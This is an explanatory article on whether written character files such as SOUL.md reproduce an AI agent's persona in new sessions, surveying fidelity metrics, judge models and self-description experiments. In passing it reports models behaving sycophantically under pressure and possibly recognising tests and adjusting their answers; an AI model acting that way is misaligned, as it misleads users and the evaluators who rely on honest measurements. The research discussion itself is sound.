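# Passing a Character to a New Language-Model Session Through a Written Description

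## Character files and what a new session receives

A character file describes in writing who an AI agent is, what it values and how it talks. A program gives this text to a language model each time the model starts work. People write such files because a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. If someone spends a month getting an assistant to be blunt, careful with money and sceptical of rumours, a new session will have none of those traits unless somebody, or the assistant itself, wrote them down. Most of the experiments on whether a written description is enough to reproduce a character date from 2025 and 2026.

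### Weights, sessions and the context window

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and each running copy, or instance, uses the same weights. Ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights, so what a user tells one instance can't reach another through them.

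The output also depends on the text the instance receives. OpenClaw's *Context*, part of the documentation for a widely used agent program, defines context as everything the program sends to the model for a run, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, attachments, and tool results. The context window is the upper limit on that text. Anthropic gives a limit of 1 million tokens for its recent Claude models, or roughly 4 million characters of English.

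A session is one run with its own context. Within a session, the model seems to remember what the user wrote ten minutes ago, but only because the earlier messages are still part of the text it receives. A new session starts without that text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, call this a fundamental limitation for an agent that should serve the same person across many sessions. The agent has to find out preferences, constraints and the results of past tasks again unless they were stored outside the context window.

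Such stored text usually goes in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. Developers train models to treat the system prompt as standing instructions, with more authority than a passing remark from the user. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* relies on this, citing OpenAI's advice that tone and high-level behaviour belong in the high-priority layer of the prompt. A system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike character training, in which a developer changes the weights to give the model a certain personality.

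### The files in use

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are open-source programs that run a language model as a personal agent. Hermes Agent is made by the company Nous Research. According to Zhu and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of people had connected OpenClaw to their messages, email, calendars and files within weeks of its release. Both programs keep an agent's character and notes in plain text files on the user's machine. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what is saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state".

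The two programs use largely the same file names, and the files do similar jobs. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describe them as follows.

| File | What it holds | Loading in OpenClaw | Loading in Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Start of every ordinary session | Start of every ordinary session, as the first text in the system prompt |
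| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions (OpenClaw); instructions for one project (Hermes) | Start of every session | Start of a session in that project's folder |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions, things learned | Main private session only | Start of session, as a fixed snapshot |
| USER.md | The user's preferences and profile | Start of every ordinary session | Start of session, as a fixed snapshot |

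Hermes gives SOUL.md a more prominent position than OpenClaw does. According to Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md*, Hermes inserts the file verbatim, with no added wording, in place of a built-in identity. If the file opens by describing a pragmatic senior engineer, that description is the first thing the model receives. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* gives the order of the rest: guidance on tools, then the project's instructions, and the memory snapshots towards the end. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, OpenClaw appends its files together under the heading Project Context, alongside fixed sections on tools, safety and the working folder.

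The character text is a small part of the system prompt. In a sample printout in OpenClaw's guide to context, SOUL.md accounts for 912 of the prompt's 38,412 characters, or about 2.4%. It could be far longer, since OpenClaw's default limits are 20,000 characters for most of these files and 60,000 for all of them together. OpenClaw cuts anything larger before it reaches the model. Hermes also allows SOUL.md at least 20,000 characters, but Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* gives much tighter limits for the agent's own notes: 2,200 characters for MEMORY.md and 1,375 for USER.md, or about a page and a half in total.

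The programs differ in who may write the character file. In Hermes, the user writes SOUL.md and the agent writes the two memory files. In OpenClaw, the agent may also rewrite its own character file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the text a new agent starts with, ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and asks it to tell the user when it does. The template also tells the model, "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files *are* your memory."

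An edit may take a while to have any effect. Hermes builds the system prompt when a session starts and normally leaves it alone, so a note saved at noon goes to disk at noon and reaches the prompt in the next session. (Until then the agent can still use the information, since the conversation in which it came up is still in the context.)

Some sessions receive only part of this set. When an OpenClaw agent hands part of a job to a helper session, the helper receives AGENTS.md, which contains the agent's rules, and some notes on tools, but not SOUL.md, which describes its character. In group chats, an OpenClaw agent keeps its character but doesn't receive MEMORY.md, which contains its private notes. Hermes gives its helpers the built-in identity instead of the user's.

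Users can also move the files between systems. Nous Research supplies a script that copies an OpenClaw SOUL.md directly into Hermes and converts the memory files into Hermes entries.

### Facts, rules and stances

Here is an invented file of three lines:

```
You work with Ana on a tax project.
Ask before deleting files.
You are wary of claims you have not checked.
```

In OpenClaw, these lines would probably go in MEMORY.md, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md respectively. They look alike on the page but require very different things of the session that receives them.

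The line about Ana is a fact, so if someone asks the new session whom it works with, the session only has to repeat what is in the prompt. If the answer is wrong, the likely cause is a simple fault, such as a file that didn't load or a line that fell outside the size limit.

"Ask before deleting files" is a rule that names a situation and an action. The session has to recognise the situation when it arises, perhaps hours into another task. Some cases are borderline, such as overwriting a file, but a careful author can reduce their number by writing more. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the agent should confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not ask for, and prefer moving files to the trash over deleting them permanently. Anyone with a log of the commands can check whether the session complied. Software can even enforce such a rule without the model's help. OpenClaw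 describes the safety text in its own prompt as advisory and directs users who want hard enforcement to approval settings and tool restrictions.

The line about wariness describes a stance, a disposition to respond in a certain way, which no approval setting will enforce. Suppose Ana forwards an email in which a friend writes that the whole cost of a home office is deductible, and asks the session to put it in the return. Nothing in the file mentions emails, friends or deductions. The session has to notice that the email contains an unchecked claim and that a mistake would matter, then decide how to check it and whether to hold up the return meanwhile. It also has to recognize when wariness is unnecessary. A session that asks Ana to prove her date of birth, or adds a note to every sentence warning that it hasn't been verified, follows the wording of the line but lacks the disposition it describes.

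The grammar of a line doesn't reliably show whether a session can follow it literally or must use judgement. OpenClaw's template forbids "half-baked replies" on messaging services, which looks like a rule, but the session must judge which replies are half-baked. Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes* lists pushing back "when the user is wrong" as a good line for SOUL.md, and the session must likewise judge when the user is wrong. A line meant to convey a trait can also be written as a literal rule. OpenClaw's personality guide suggests a rule against opening a reply with "Great question". The aim is evidently an assistant that doesn't flatter, but a session can obey the rule and still flatter in its second sentence.

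Authors often turn stances into rules because rules are easier to follow and check, but a list of rules covers only the situations its author thought of. Vague st ​ances have a different problem, which is that they could be removed from the file without anyone noticing a difference. OpenClaw's guide gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad line, and Nous Research warns against filler such as "be helpful" because the agent already tries to be.

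### Having the stance or knowing about it

A fresh session given the three-line file and asked whether it is wary of unchecked claims will almost certainly answer yes, because the prompt contains the answer. Two sessions could both answer yes and then handle the friend's email differently, with one looking up the deduction and the other typing the figure into the return. Enactment means acting on a described value in a new situation, as opposed to reciting it. The question about any character file is therefore whether the new session shares the stance, meaning that it acts as the original would have, or only has the information that somebody described one.

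One reasonable expectation is that a model can play any character that a text specifies. Its training covered an enormous range of human writing, with both cautious and reckless accountants in it, and a description at the top of the context makes one kind of continuation more likely than another. The original session's wariness came entirely from its weights and its context. A new instance of the same model has the same weights, so the right text should make it equally wary. That text may be hard to provide, because the original's wariness may have rested on weeks of conversation, which the file compresses into nine words. Someone who holds this view will attribute a poor result to a thin description and go back to improve the file.

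The other expectation is that trained tendencies prevail and the file changes only the surface. Developers train a model into a default persona with its own habits of agreeing, hedging and refusing, and a paragraph in the prompt doesn't change the weights that produce those habits. On this view, the file will change vocabulary and length, because instructions about those are easy to follow, but in situations the file doesn't cover, the model will do what it would have done anyway. This can make a transfer look successful even if the file had no effect. If the original and new sessions use the same model, and it is cautious by training, the new session will be cautious with or without the file.

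In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents, with about 400 scheduled activations each. Four agents differed from a control only in their character file, SOUL.md, and all five ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they behaved very differently. Oracle averaged 9 words per post or comment, Explainer averaged 261, and the control averaged 92. Contrarian, which had an adversarial character, used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, compared with 10.8 for the control.

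Four more agents kept the default SOUL.md and ran on different models. They differed as well, from 96 words per post for GPT 5.4 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 13.6 to 20.2 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences. One description came out in four manners, which is what someone who trusts trained tendencies would predict, although the spread was narrower than the one that SOUL.md produced. (Comparing these four with the control is less safe than it looks. The control's scheduled prompt told it to engage according to its SOUL.md personality, and theirs did not.)

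Wilson and colleagues also report that hedging phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" stayed rare in all thirteen agents, and suggest that assertiveness comes from the model and can't be configured through a file. That would be good evidence for the surface view, since hedging is close to caution, but the file seems to have changed hedging a good deal. Contrarian hedged at 0.92% of words and the control at 0.26%. At their average post lengths, that is roughly one hedge per post for Contrarian and one every four posts for the control. The hedging rates look tiny beside the disagreement rates because hedges are counted per word and disagreements per sentence.

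Each condition had only one agent, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The largest effect, on length, is the least informative about stances, because Oracle was told to speak rarely and any session can follow that rule. Contrarian's disagreement is closer to a disposition, but it was measured by counting expressions, including "but" and "actually". An agent that objects only to weak arguments can therefore get the same score as one that objects to everything.

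## How to tell whether a disposition has been carried over

Suppose Ana's new session reads the three-line file, receives the friend's email about the home office, and looks up the deduction before touching the return, as the old assistant would have. This is weak evidence that the file carried the disposition over, because a session without the file might have looked it up too. The old session might also not have checked every time it received the same email. To tell whether the file made the difference, Ana would need to know what a session does without it and how much the old session's behavior varied on the same input.

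### Baseline, ceiling and gain

In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) measured both quantities. They gave ten models 110 choices between two short options, such as whether to use a memorable rounded figure in a headline or the exact figure with its decimals. A model's output is partly random, so they asked each question several times and recorded how often the model chose each option. The resulting list of probabilities is the model's profile. A fidelity score, F, measures how similar two profiles are on a scale from 0 to 1.

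Baseline similarity is the receiver's fidelity to the author (the model the text describes) before the receiver has read anything about the author. In this experiment it averaged about 0.89. The repeatability ceiling is the fidelity between the author and a rerun of the author under the same prompt, which averaged 0.979. Transfer gain is the receiver's fidelity to the author after reading the text, minus the baseline. A receiver that scores 0.89 after reading a description seems very close to the author but has typically gained nothing. The gain is negative if the text makes the receiver less like the author.

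The gain can be no larger than the distance between the baseline and the ceiling, which varies with the models. Babu and colleagues tested most of their models in groups of three. The baseline averaged 0.863 in one group and 0.913 in another, so a gain of 0.05 would cover less than half of the distance to the ceiling in the first group and about three quarters of it in the second.

If the receiver is a new instance of the same model, it will already show the model's native dispositions fully without the file. The file can only add something where an instruction or a long conversation has made the author differ from a fresh instance. To test for this, Ana would have to compare the old session, with its month of context, against two new sessions, one with the file and one without.

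### The fidelity score by hand

The score uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Fidelity is 1 minus the mean divergence over all questions. For a question with two options, let p be the probability that the author picks A and q the probability that the receiver does:

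```
H(x) = -x log2(x) - (1 - x) log2(1 - x)
divergence = H((p + q) / 2) - (H(p) + H(q)) / 2
F = 1 - mean divergence
```

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a choice. It is 0 for a certain choice and 1 for a coin toss.

Suppose the author always picks A and the receiver picks A half the time. Then p is 1, q is 0.5, and their average is 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.811. The author's entropy is 0 and the receiver's is 1, so their average entropy is 0.5. The divergence is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311, and the item scores 1 − 0.311 = 0.689. If the test has two more questions, one that both models answer identically, which scores 1, and one on which they always choose opposite options, which scores 0, the mean is (0.689 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.563.

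A receiver that tosses a coin on every question would score 0.689 against an author who is always certain. High scores can also hide a fair amount of disagreement. Two models could have a baseline of 0.89 if they took opposite sides on 12 of the 110 questions and agreed perfectly on the rest, or if one was certain and the other tossed a coin on 39 questions and they agreed on the others.

The same arithmetic shows why a model doesn't score 1 against itself. If it has no preference on a question, it may pick A in one of four attempts in one run and in three of four in the next. That question scores 0.811 even though the model hasn't changed.

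### What the controls exclude

Running the same model twice with the same prompt shows how much its choices vary by chance. If a receiver's choices shift by no more than that after it is given the file, the shift is no evidence that the file had an effect.

A larger shift may still be unrelated to what the file describes, because almost any text in the system prompt changes a model's choices somewhat. Babu and colleagues replaced the description with about 500 words on ocean currents, and the average model's fidelity to its own usual profile fell from 0.979 to 0.954. A passage of similar length about everyday scenes lowered it to 0.943. Neither passage contained opinions or values. Unrelated prose of equal length therefore provides a baseline for how much any text shifts a model's choices. The baseline is imperfect because a character file is usually written in the first or second person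 and contains instructions.

As a closer control, Babu and colleagues also gave each receiver a description of a third model and measured the receiver's fidelity to the original author. Reading any AI's account of itself might make a receiver more cautious. If the author happened to be cautious too, the receiver would move towards it whichever model the text described. Only the additional fidelity from the author's own description, compared with the other description, counts as specific to the author.

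Asking each question with the options in both orders shows whether a model is choosing by position. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tested and rejected, changed its choice with the order on 78% of questions. A model that always takes the first option scores 50% across the two orders, which correctly shows no preference. A text can also create a position bias. When Babu and colleagues gave receivers a list of the author's past choices with the chosen option always first, receivers picked the first option 62.7% of the time instead of 49.5%. This made them look less like the author for a reason unrelated to preferences.

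A test can also miss a transfer, for instance if its prompts are too weak to change a model's choices. Babu and colleagues found no average gain from the descriptions that models with no assigned character write of themselves. That result would mean little if nothing else had worked either, but receivers that read a list of the author's answers to the test questions reached a fidelity of about 0.96, so prompts could change their choices.

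### Questionnaires, choices, conversations and actions

Fidelity measures only what the test elicits, and a list of forced two-way choices elicits very little of how an assistant talks. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) borrows a distinction from personality psychology between self-reports, ratings by observers and direct observation of behaviour. Questionnaires are self-reports, and the observer ratings come from a judge model (a language model that reads replies and scores them). Forced choices fall somewhere between self-report and behaviour, since the model commits to an option but the choice has no consequences.

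| Instrument | What researchers record | Tone and enthusiasm | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The model's ratings of statements about itself | Only as self-description | Only as self-description |
| Forced choice | Which of two options the model picks | No | Yes, if the options differ in risk |
| Open conversation with a judge model | A score for each reply | Yes | As far as it shows in the wording |
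| Observed actions | What the session does with files, tools and messages | Hardly | Yes |

Questionnaires are easy to give and produce stable results, but those results may bear little relation to behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to every model 30 times. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, where 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait closest to caution, although people rated that trait more reliably than any other. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded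 than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Contreras compared models with one another, so a questionnaire might still detect a change that a file causes within one model. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which tested whether eleven models' questionnaire answers predicted their behaviour in four tasks, including a card game about risk and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others. Questions about the specific task predicted behaviour better than general questions about personality. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.47 when the questionnaire came first in the same session, but −0.07 when the two took place in separate sessions, apparently because the answers had been priming the behaviour. For honesty, separating the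 sessions reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.53.

The researchers then gave the models 30 character descriptions. Questionnaire answers became more consistent between sessions in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but the descriptions did not restore a missing link between answers and behaviour across sessions in any of the eleven models. A character file can probably produce the same false reassurance, because the session can take its answers straight from the file. According to *Your LLM, Your Style*, models may also recognise that they are being tested and adjust their answers.

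Forced choices are harder to answer by copying, provided the file doesn't mention the situation. They also give the exact probabilities needed for the fidelity score. But each answer is a single letter, so a curt session and a gushing one could make identical choices. Babu and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover style, voice or reasoning. One of their models, Gemma 4 31B, often declined to state any preference after reading a description it had written of itself. The score leaves out replies without a usable choice, so a file that makes a session refuse more often could seem to have changed very little.

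Open conversation is the natural place to look for tone and enthusiasm, and measuring changes there doesn't always require a judge. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) ask a simulated client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during a conversation. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and define drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This measures the size of a change but not its direction. It also counts every change as a departure from the character, even if the client began anxious and the conversation calmed it down. The method still relies partly on self-report, because the questions are about the client's own state.

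Observed actions are the best evidence of caution. A researcher could send Ana's new session twenty emails, half with unchecked claims and half with claims that her records already confirm, and log what the session looks up before editing the return. The confirmed claims matter because a session that checks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test also needs more than one kind of situation, since behaviour depends on what came before. Kocielnik and colleagues measured sycophantic behaviour in the same models under matched settings, with and without a preceding questionnaire, and found a correlation of −0.02 between the two conditions.

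Counting words can be a poor substitute for observing actions. Contreras counted refusal phrases as a sign of guardedness, but the count had a correlation of −0.42 with human ratings, meaning that people tended to find models that used more of these phrases *less* guarded. Contreras discarded the measure. The number of exclamation marks, an obvious measure of enthusiasm, had almost no relation to how responsive people found a model. The count of disagreement phrases in the Moltbook experiment was not checked against human ratings.

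### How far to trust a judge model

Most experiments on persona use models as judges because human judges are slow and expensive. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the reliability of judge models is mixed, and much depends on how fine a distinction the model has to make.

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise who is speaking, a skill that a judge of character would seem to need. It took dialogue from novels, screenplays and educational videos and asked models to pick the speaker from four or five candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the test kept only cases on which another language model had been unsure of the right answer. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

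Newer judges still have trouble telling similar characters apart. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) had judges score how well a reply fits a personality description. GPT-5.4 scored the correct match above its opposite (high agreeableness against low, for example) in 97% of cases. When the two alternatives involved a different trait, such as extraversion in place of agreeableness, it scored the correct match above both in only 44.6%. Part of that drop probably comes from the five-point scale, because a tie counts as a failure. In pairwise comparisons, where a tie counts as half, GPT-5.4 reached 78.9%.

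Li and colleagues got better results by replacing the single score with separate estimates of a reply's approach to the task, treatment of the other person, and style. With the smaller model Qwen2.5 as judge, strict accuracy on the similar characters rose from 36.5% to 68.2%. Pairwise accuracy rose less, from 71.7% to 80.9%, so some of the improvement in strict accuracy may come from fewer ties. They also found that results from ordinary judging changed with the judge model, the scale (five-point or seven-point), and the randomness setting. Scores from experiments with different judges are therefore not comparable, even if both use a five-point scale.

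*From Facts to Insights* (2026) compares GPT-5.1's scores as a judge with those of two human annotators on 200 role-play queries. The correlations were 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.88 between the annotators themselves. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge's scores for dialogue were within one point of a human's in 94% of cases but identical in only 64%. On a five-point scale, one point may be the difference between the old assistant's caution and the new one's. Averaging over many replies reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every reply.

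Contreras found that three judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than human ratings did (0.44). A written description that merely makes replies longer could therefore change a judge's score more than a person's. Across all five traits, the average correlation between judges' and people's ratings was 0.51, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. Judges' ratings of responsiveness also agreed more with the models' self-reports (0.53) than people's ratings did (0.18). That difference comes from a single test with 25 models, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between a judge and a questionnaire as confirmation that either is right.

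A judge model is probably good enough to tell Contrarian from an agent with the default SOUL.md. Judging whether a new session is *as* wary as the old one requires a much finer distinction, and the model's answer needs to be checked against human ratings of the same replies.

### Identity as a list of active parts

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, define identity in a way that requires no judgement of tone. They break an agent's identity into parts, such as a name, a role and a constraint. A part is active when the text or setting that carries it can affect the model's next output. The distance between two states of the agent is the share of parts active in one but not the other.

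Identifiability is 1 if the current state is within a chosen distance of a reference state, and 0 otherwise. Continuity is 1 minus the average distance between consecutive steps over a stretch of steps. To measure consistency, a researcher asks several separate runs the same question about identity, compares the answers in pairs, and calculates the share of pairs that are sufficiently similar.

If a summary drops the line about wariness from the three-line file partway through a session, the distance from the original becomes 1/3, so identifiability is 0 with a tolerance of 0.3 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.4. Continuity is 2/3 at that step and 1 at every other, which averages 0.997 over a hundred steps even if the line never comes back. If four of five runs answer a question about wariness the same way and the fifth answers differently, six of the ten pairs match and consistency is 0.6. Consistency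 would be 1 if all five runs gave the same wrong answer.

Perrier and Bennett mainly warn that an agent can recall every part of its identity without ever having all of them active at once. If a program retrieves notes as needed, the rule about deleting files might be in the context at one step and the line about wariness at the next. The agent would answer correctly about each, but could make a decision that requires both when only one is in the context. They propose two persistence scores to detect this. The weak score counts the periods in which every part was active at some point, and the strong score counts those in which all parts were active at the same step. OpenClaw's ordinary sessions avoid the problem for anything in SOUL.md, because that file is always in the prompt.

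These definitions don't measure enactment. With all three lines in its prompt, Ana's session has perfect identifiability, continuity and persistence even as it types the friend's unchecked figure into the return. Consistency doesn't measure enactment either, because it is based on the session's answers about itself. Perrier and Bennett's description of an agent's state covers the context, memory, settings and retrieved documents, but not the weights, so if Ana gave the same file to a different model, identifiability would still be 1, however differently that model behaved.

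## What happens when a model describes itself and another instance reads it

OpenClaw invites its agents to revise their own character files, so a new session may receive a model's description of itself. That description may be wrong about the model's tendencies, and even if it is accurate, the new session may not act on it.

### What a model knows about its own tendencies

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. It can correctly call itself a language model because its training text contained that statement. It can also read its earlier replies in a conversation and infer that it is cautious, as any outsider could. Researchers who study introspection look specifically for facts that a model can report about itself better than an outsider with the same evidence could.

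Some cases of self-knowledge come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way without describing the behaviour to them, and the models could describe it afterwards. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on samples of insecure code and could then state, "The code I write is insecure". In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues produced the same ability with about the smallest change that a common fine-tuning method allows. They also found that the ability stayed within one domain, so a model that can name one of its habits may be unable to name others. One pronounced habit is probably also easier to describe than the many mild tendencies of a default persona.

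In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model knows more about itself than an observer can learn from its behaviour. They asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would favour wealth, and then checked the prediction against the actual answer. Before training for the task, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

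The researchers then trained each model on the same facts about a different model. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers with only 31.8% accuracy. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy. Each model therefore seems to have had some access to itself that the other lacked.

This advantage disappeared on the questions that come closest to character. The models could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the length of their reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues also tested a form of sycophancy, whether a model changes its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. A model may therefore predict the second letter of its next word better than another model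 can, without being better at predicting whether it will give way under pressure. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested what models can report about their internal states without special training. He recorded the internal activity produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models often add details that nobody can verify. The experiment also concerns momentary states, and a model could detect one without being able to describe how it usually behaves.

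*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a demanding standard for claims that a model can introspect. A model should report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, more accurately than another model that reads the same text. Babu and colleagues report that the models in that study did not meet this standard.

Another approach compares models' descriptions of their habits with records of their behaviour. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user and classified each run on 23 habits, such as when the model asks questions and whether it states its assumptions. They then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each habit. A model's usual answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Claude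 Haiku 4.5 scored 34.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra 69.6%. Some of the success may not require self-knowledge, because the models' profiles overlapped by about 80% on average and a model that described a typical assistant would often be right about itself.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker relation in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They extracted six traits from 27,803 recorded agent runs by 80 models and compared them with the models' answers to a standard human personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In people, self-reports and matching behaviour correlate at about 0.30. Poorly matched traits may explain part of the gap. For example, the researchers paired extraversion with a trait they call energetic, which reflects phrases such as "let me check".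 However, Contreras's questionnaire, which he wrote specifically for language models, did no better.

### Ten models and their self-descriptions

How accurately a model describes itself might not determine how well the description works as an instruction. Babu and colleagues therefore tested what happens when another session reads the description, instead of checking its accuracy. They named their test after the quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. If an assistant's persona is a character that text can specify, and the model can write that text, then a different model that receives it should make the same choices as the one that wrote it.

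The researchers used ten models from nine labs, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model first answered the 110 questions with only "You are a helpful assistant" as its system prompt. The researchers had chosen these questions from 200 candidates because each model answered them consistently, but different models gave different answers. The largest groups of questions were about how an assistant should behave, who deserves moral concern, and the model itself.

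In a separate conversation, each model described its values, preferences and personality, and how it reasons and makes decisions, in about 100, 500 or 2,000 words. This description then replaced the generic system prompt of a receiver, which answered the same 110 questions. There were three groups of three models, plus one pair with a shared base model, which gave 20 combinations of author and receiver.

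In one combination, GLM-4.5-Air read a 500-word description that DeepSeek-V3 had written of itself. GLM-4.5-Air's fidelity to DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.886 before reading to 0.831 after, a transfer gain of −0.055. The 95% interval runs from −0.099 to −0.015, so chance variation in the questions is an unlikely explanation. The score was also lower when a fresh instance of DeepSeek-V3 read the same text, at 0.929 compared with about 0.98 for a fresh instance that read nothing.

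Across all 20 combinations, the 500-word descriptions lowered fidelity from 0.892 to 0.875, an average gain of −0.018 before rounding. Ten combinations showed a clear loss and one a clear gain. Longer descriptions made no detectable difference, with average gains of −0.014 at 100 words and −0.013 at 2,000. Nor did it help to tell the author that another system would run the text in order to behave exactly as it would. (Hermes 3 70B refused to write the longer descriptions on those terms at first, though it wrote them readily when the prompt didn't mention the purpose.)

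Receivers that read unrelated prose of the same length, about ocean currents or everyday scenes, had an average fidelity of 0.883. They were at least as close to the author as receivers that read the author's description of itself.

Fidelity also fell when a new instance read its own model's 500-word description. It dropped from the repeatability ceiling of 0.979 to 0.918, compared with 0.943 to 0.954 for unrelated prose. Grok 4.3 had the largest drop, to 0.843, compared with 0.968 after reading the passage on ocean currents. The effect doesn't seem to depend on a model recognising itself, because another model's description lowered fidelity almost as much, to 0.926. Babu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the content about identity from that of the first-person voice and the instructions.

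If you give a new session of the same model a description the model wrote of its native dispositions, the new instance will resemble the original slightly less than it would with no character file.

### How the receivers moved

The receivers responded to the descriptions even though the gain was near zero. On an average question, a description changed the probability of choosing an option by 0.119, compared with 0.094 for unrelated prose and 0.044 for a rerun with nothing changed. The shift was large enough to matter, since the average gap between author and receiver was 0.160, but it was mostly in directions unrelated to the author.

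On the average figures that Babu and colleagues report, a description moves the receiver's profile about 18% of the way toward the author's. It also moves the profile sideways, at right angles to that path, by nearly 90% of the original distance between the two, though part of this movement is sampling noise. Together, these movements leave the receiver about 1.2 times as far from the author as it started. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the receiver ended up further away by this measure. Unrelated prose also moved receivers 11% of the way toward the author, perhaps because any disturbance weakens strong preferences and so brings them closer to a more moderate author.

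The direction of the shift depended more on which model read the description than on which model wrote it. Descriptions by different authors shifted the same receiver in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.53 between the shifts. Babu and colleagues also checked whether each receiver had moved further towards the true author or towards the third model in its group. Receivers moved further towards the true author in 46 of 96 cases, compared with the 48 expected by chance.

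The descriptions contained a little information about their authors. A receiver was 0.006 closer to the author after reading the author's description than after reading the third model's. This effect was smaller than the movement that both descriptions caused.

### Native and assigned dispositions

The same models could adopt a character when a text assigned one. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words each. Under the guardian policy, a model should act cautiously, preferring reversible options and human control, slowing down when the stakes are unclear, and distrusting bold claims. Under the pioneer policy, it should favour autonomy, discovery and reasonable risks. Under the ledger policy, it should judge everything by its effect on total welfare.

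DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok 4.3 each answered the questions under each policy. Those answers replaced the model's usual ones as the target. Each model also wrote a description of itself with the policy in its system prompt, in response to the same request as before. The other two models then read either the policy or this description.

Receivers gained 0.198 on average from reading the policy and 0.185 from reading the self-description, so very little was lost in the rewriting. The same three models' descriptions of their native dispositions produced a gain of −0.010 on the same questions.

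The cautious guardian policy transferred best of the three. Across its six combinations of source and receiver, it gained an average of 0.239, and the self-descriptions written under it gained 0.230. For the ledger policy, the averages were 0.131 and 0.137. When GLM-4.5-Air read DeepSeek-V3's description of itself as a guardian, its fidelity to that guardian rose from 0.708 to 0.945. With a native description, the same author and reader had produced a loss of 0.055.

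A fresh instance of the source model also recovered the assigned character. Grok 4.3's fidelity to its own guardian profile was 0.665 without any policy and 0.961 after it read the description it had written as a guardian. This is similar to an OpenClaw agent rewriting its SOUL.md and a new session of the same model loading it. An agent with an explicitly assigned character can apparently write a usable new version of the file.

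These gains call for caution, for two reasons. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that a model describing itself under a policy may restate the policy's wording. The policies also suit the test. They name no specific question, but the guardian policy covers subjects that the questions ask about, including AI oversight, expert consensus, the moral standing of humans, the model's own continuity and cultural taste. It ends by instructing the model to choose the option that fits. A line such as "You are wary of claims you have not checked" gives a model much less guidance for handling a friend's email about a home office.

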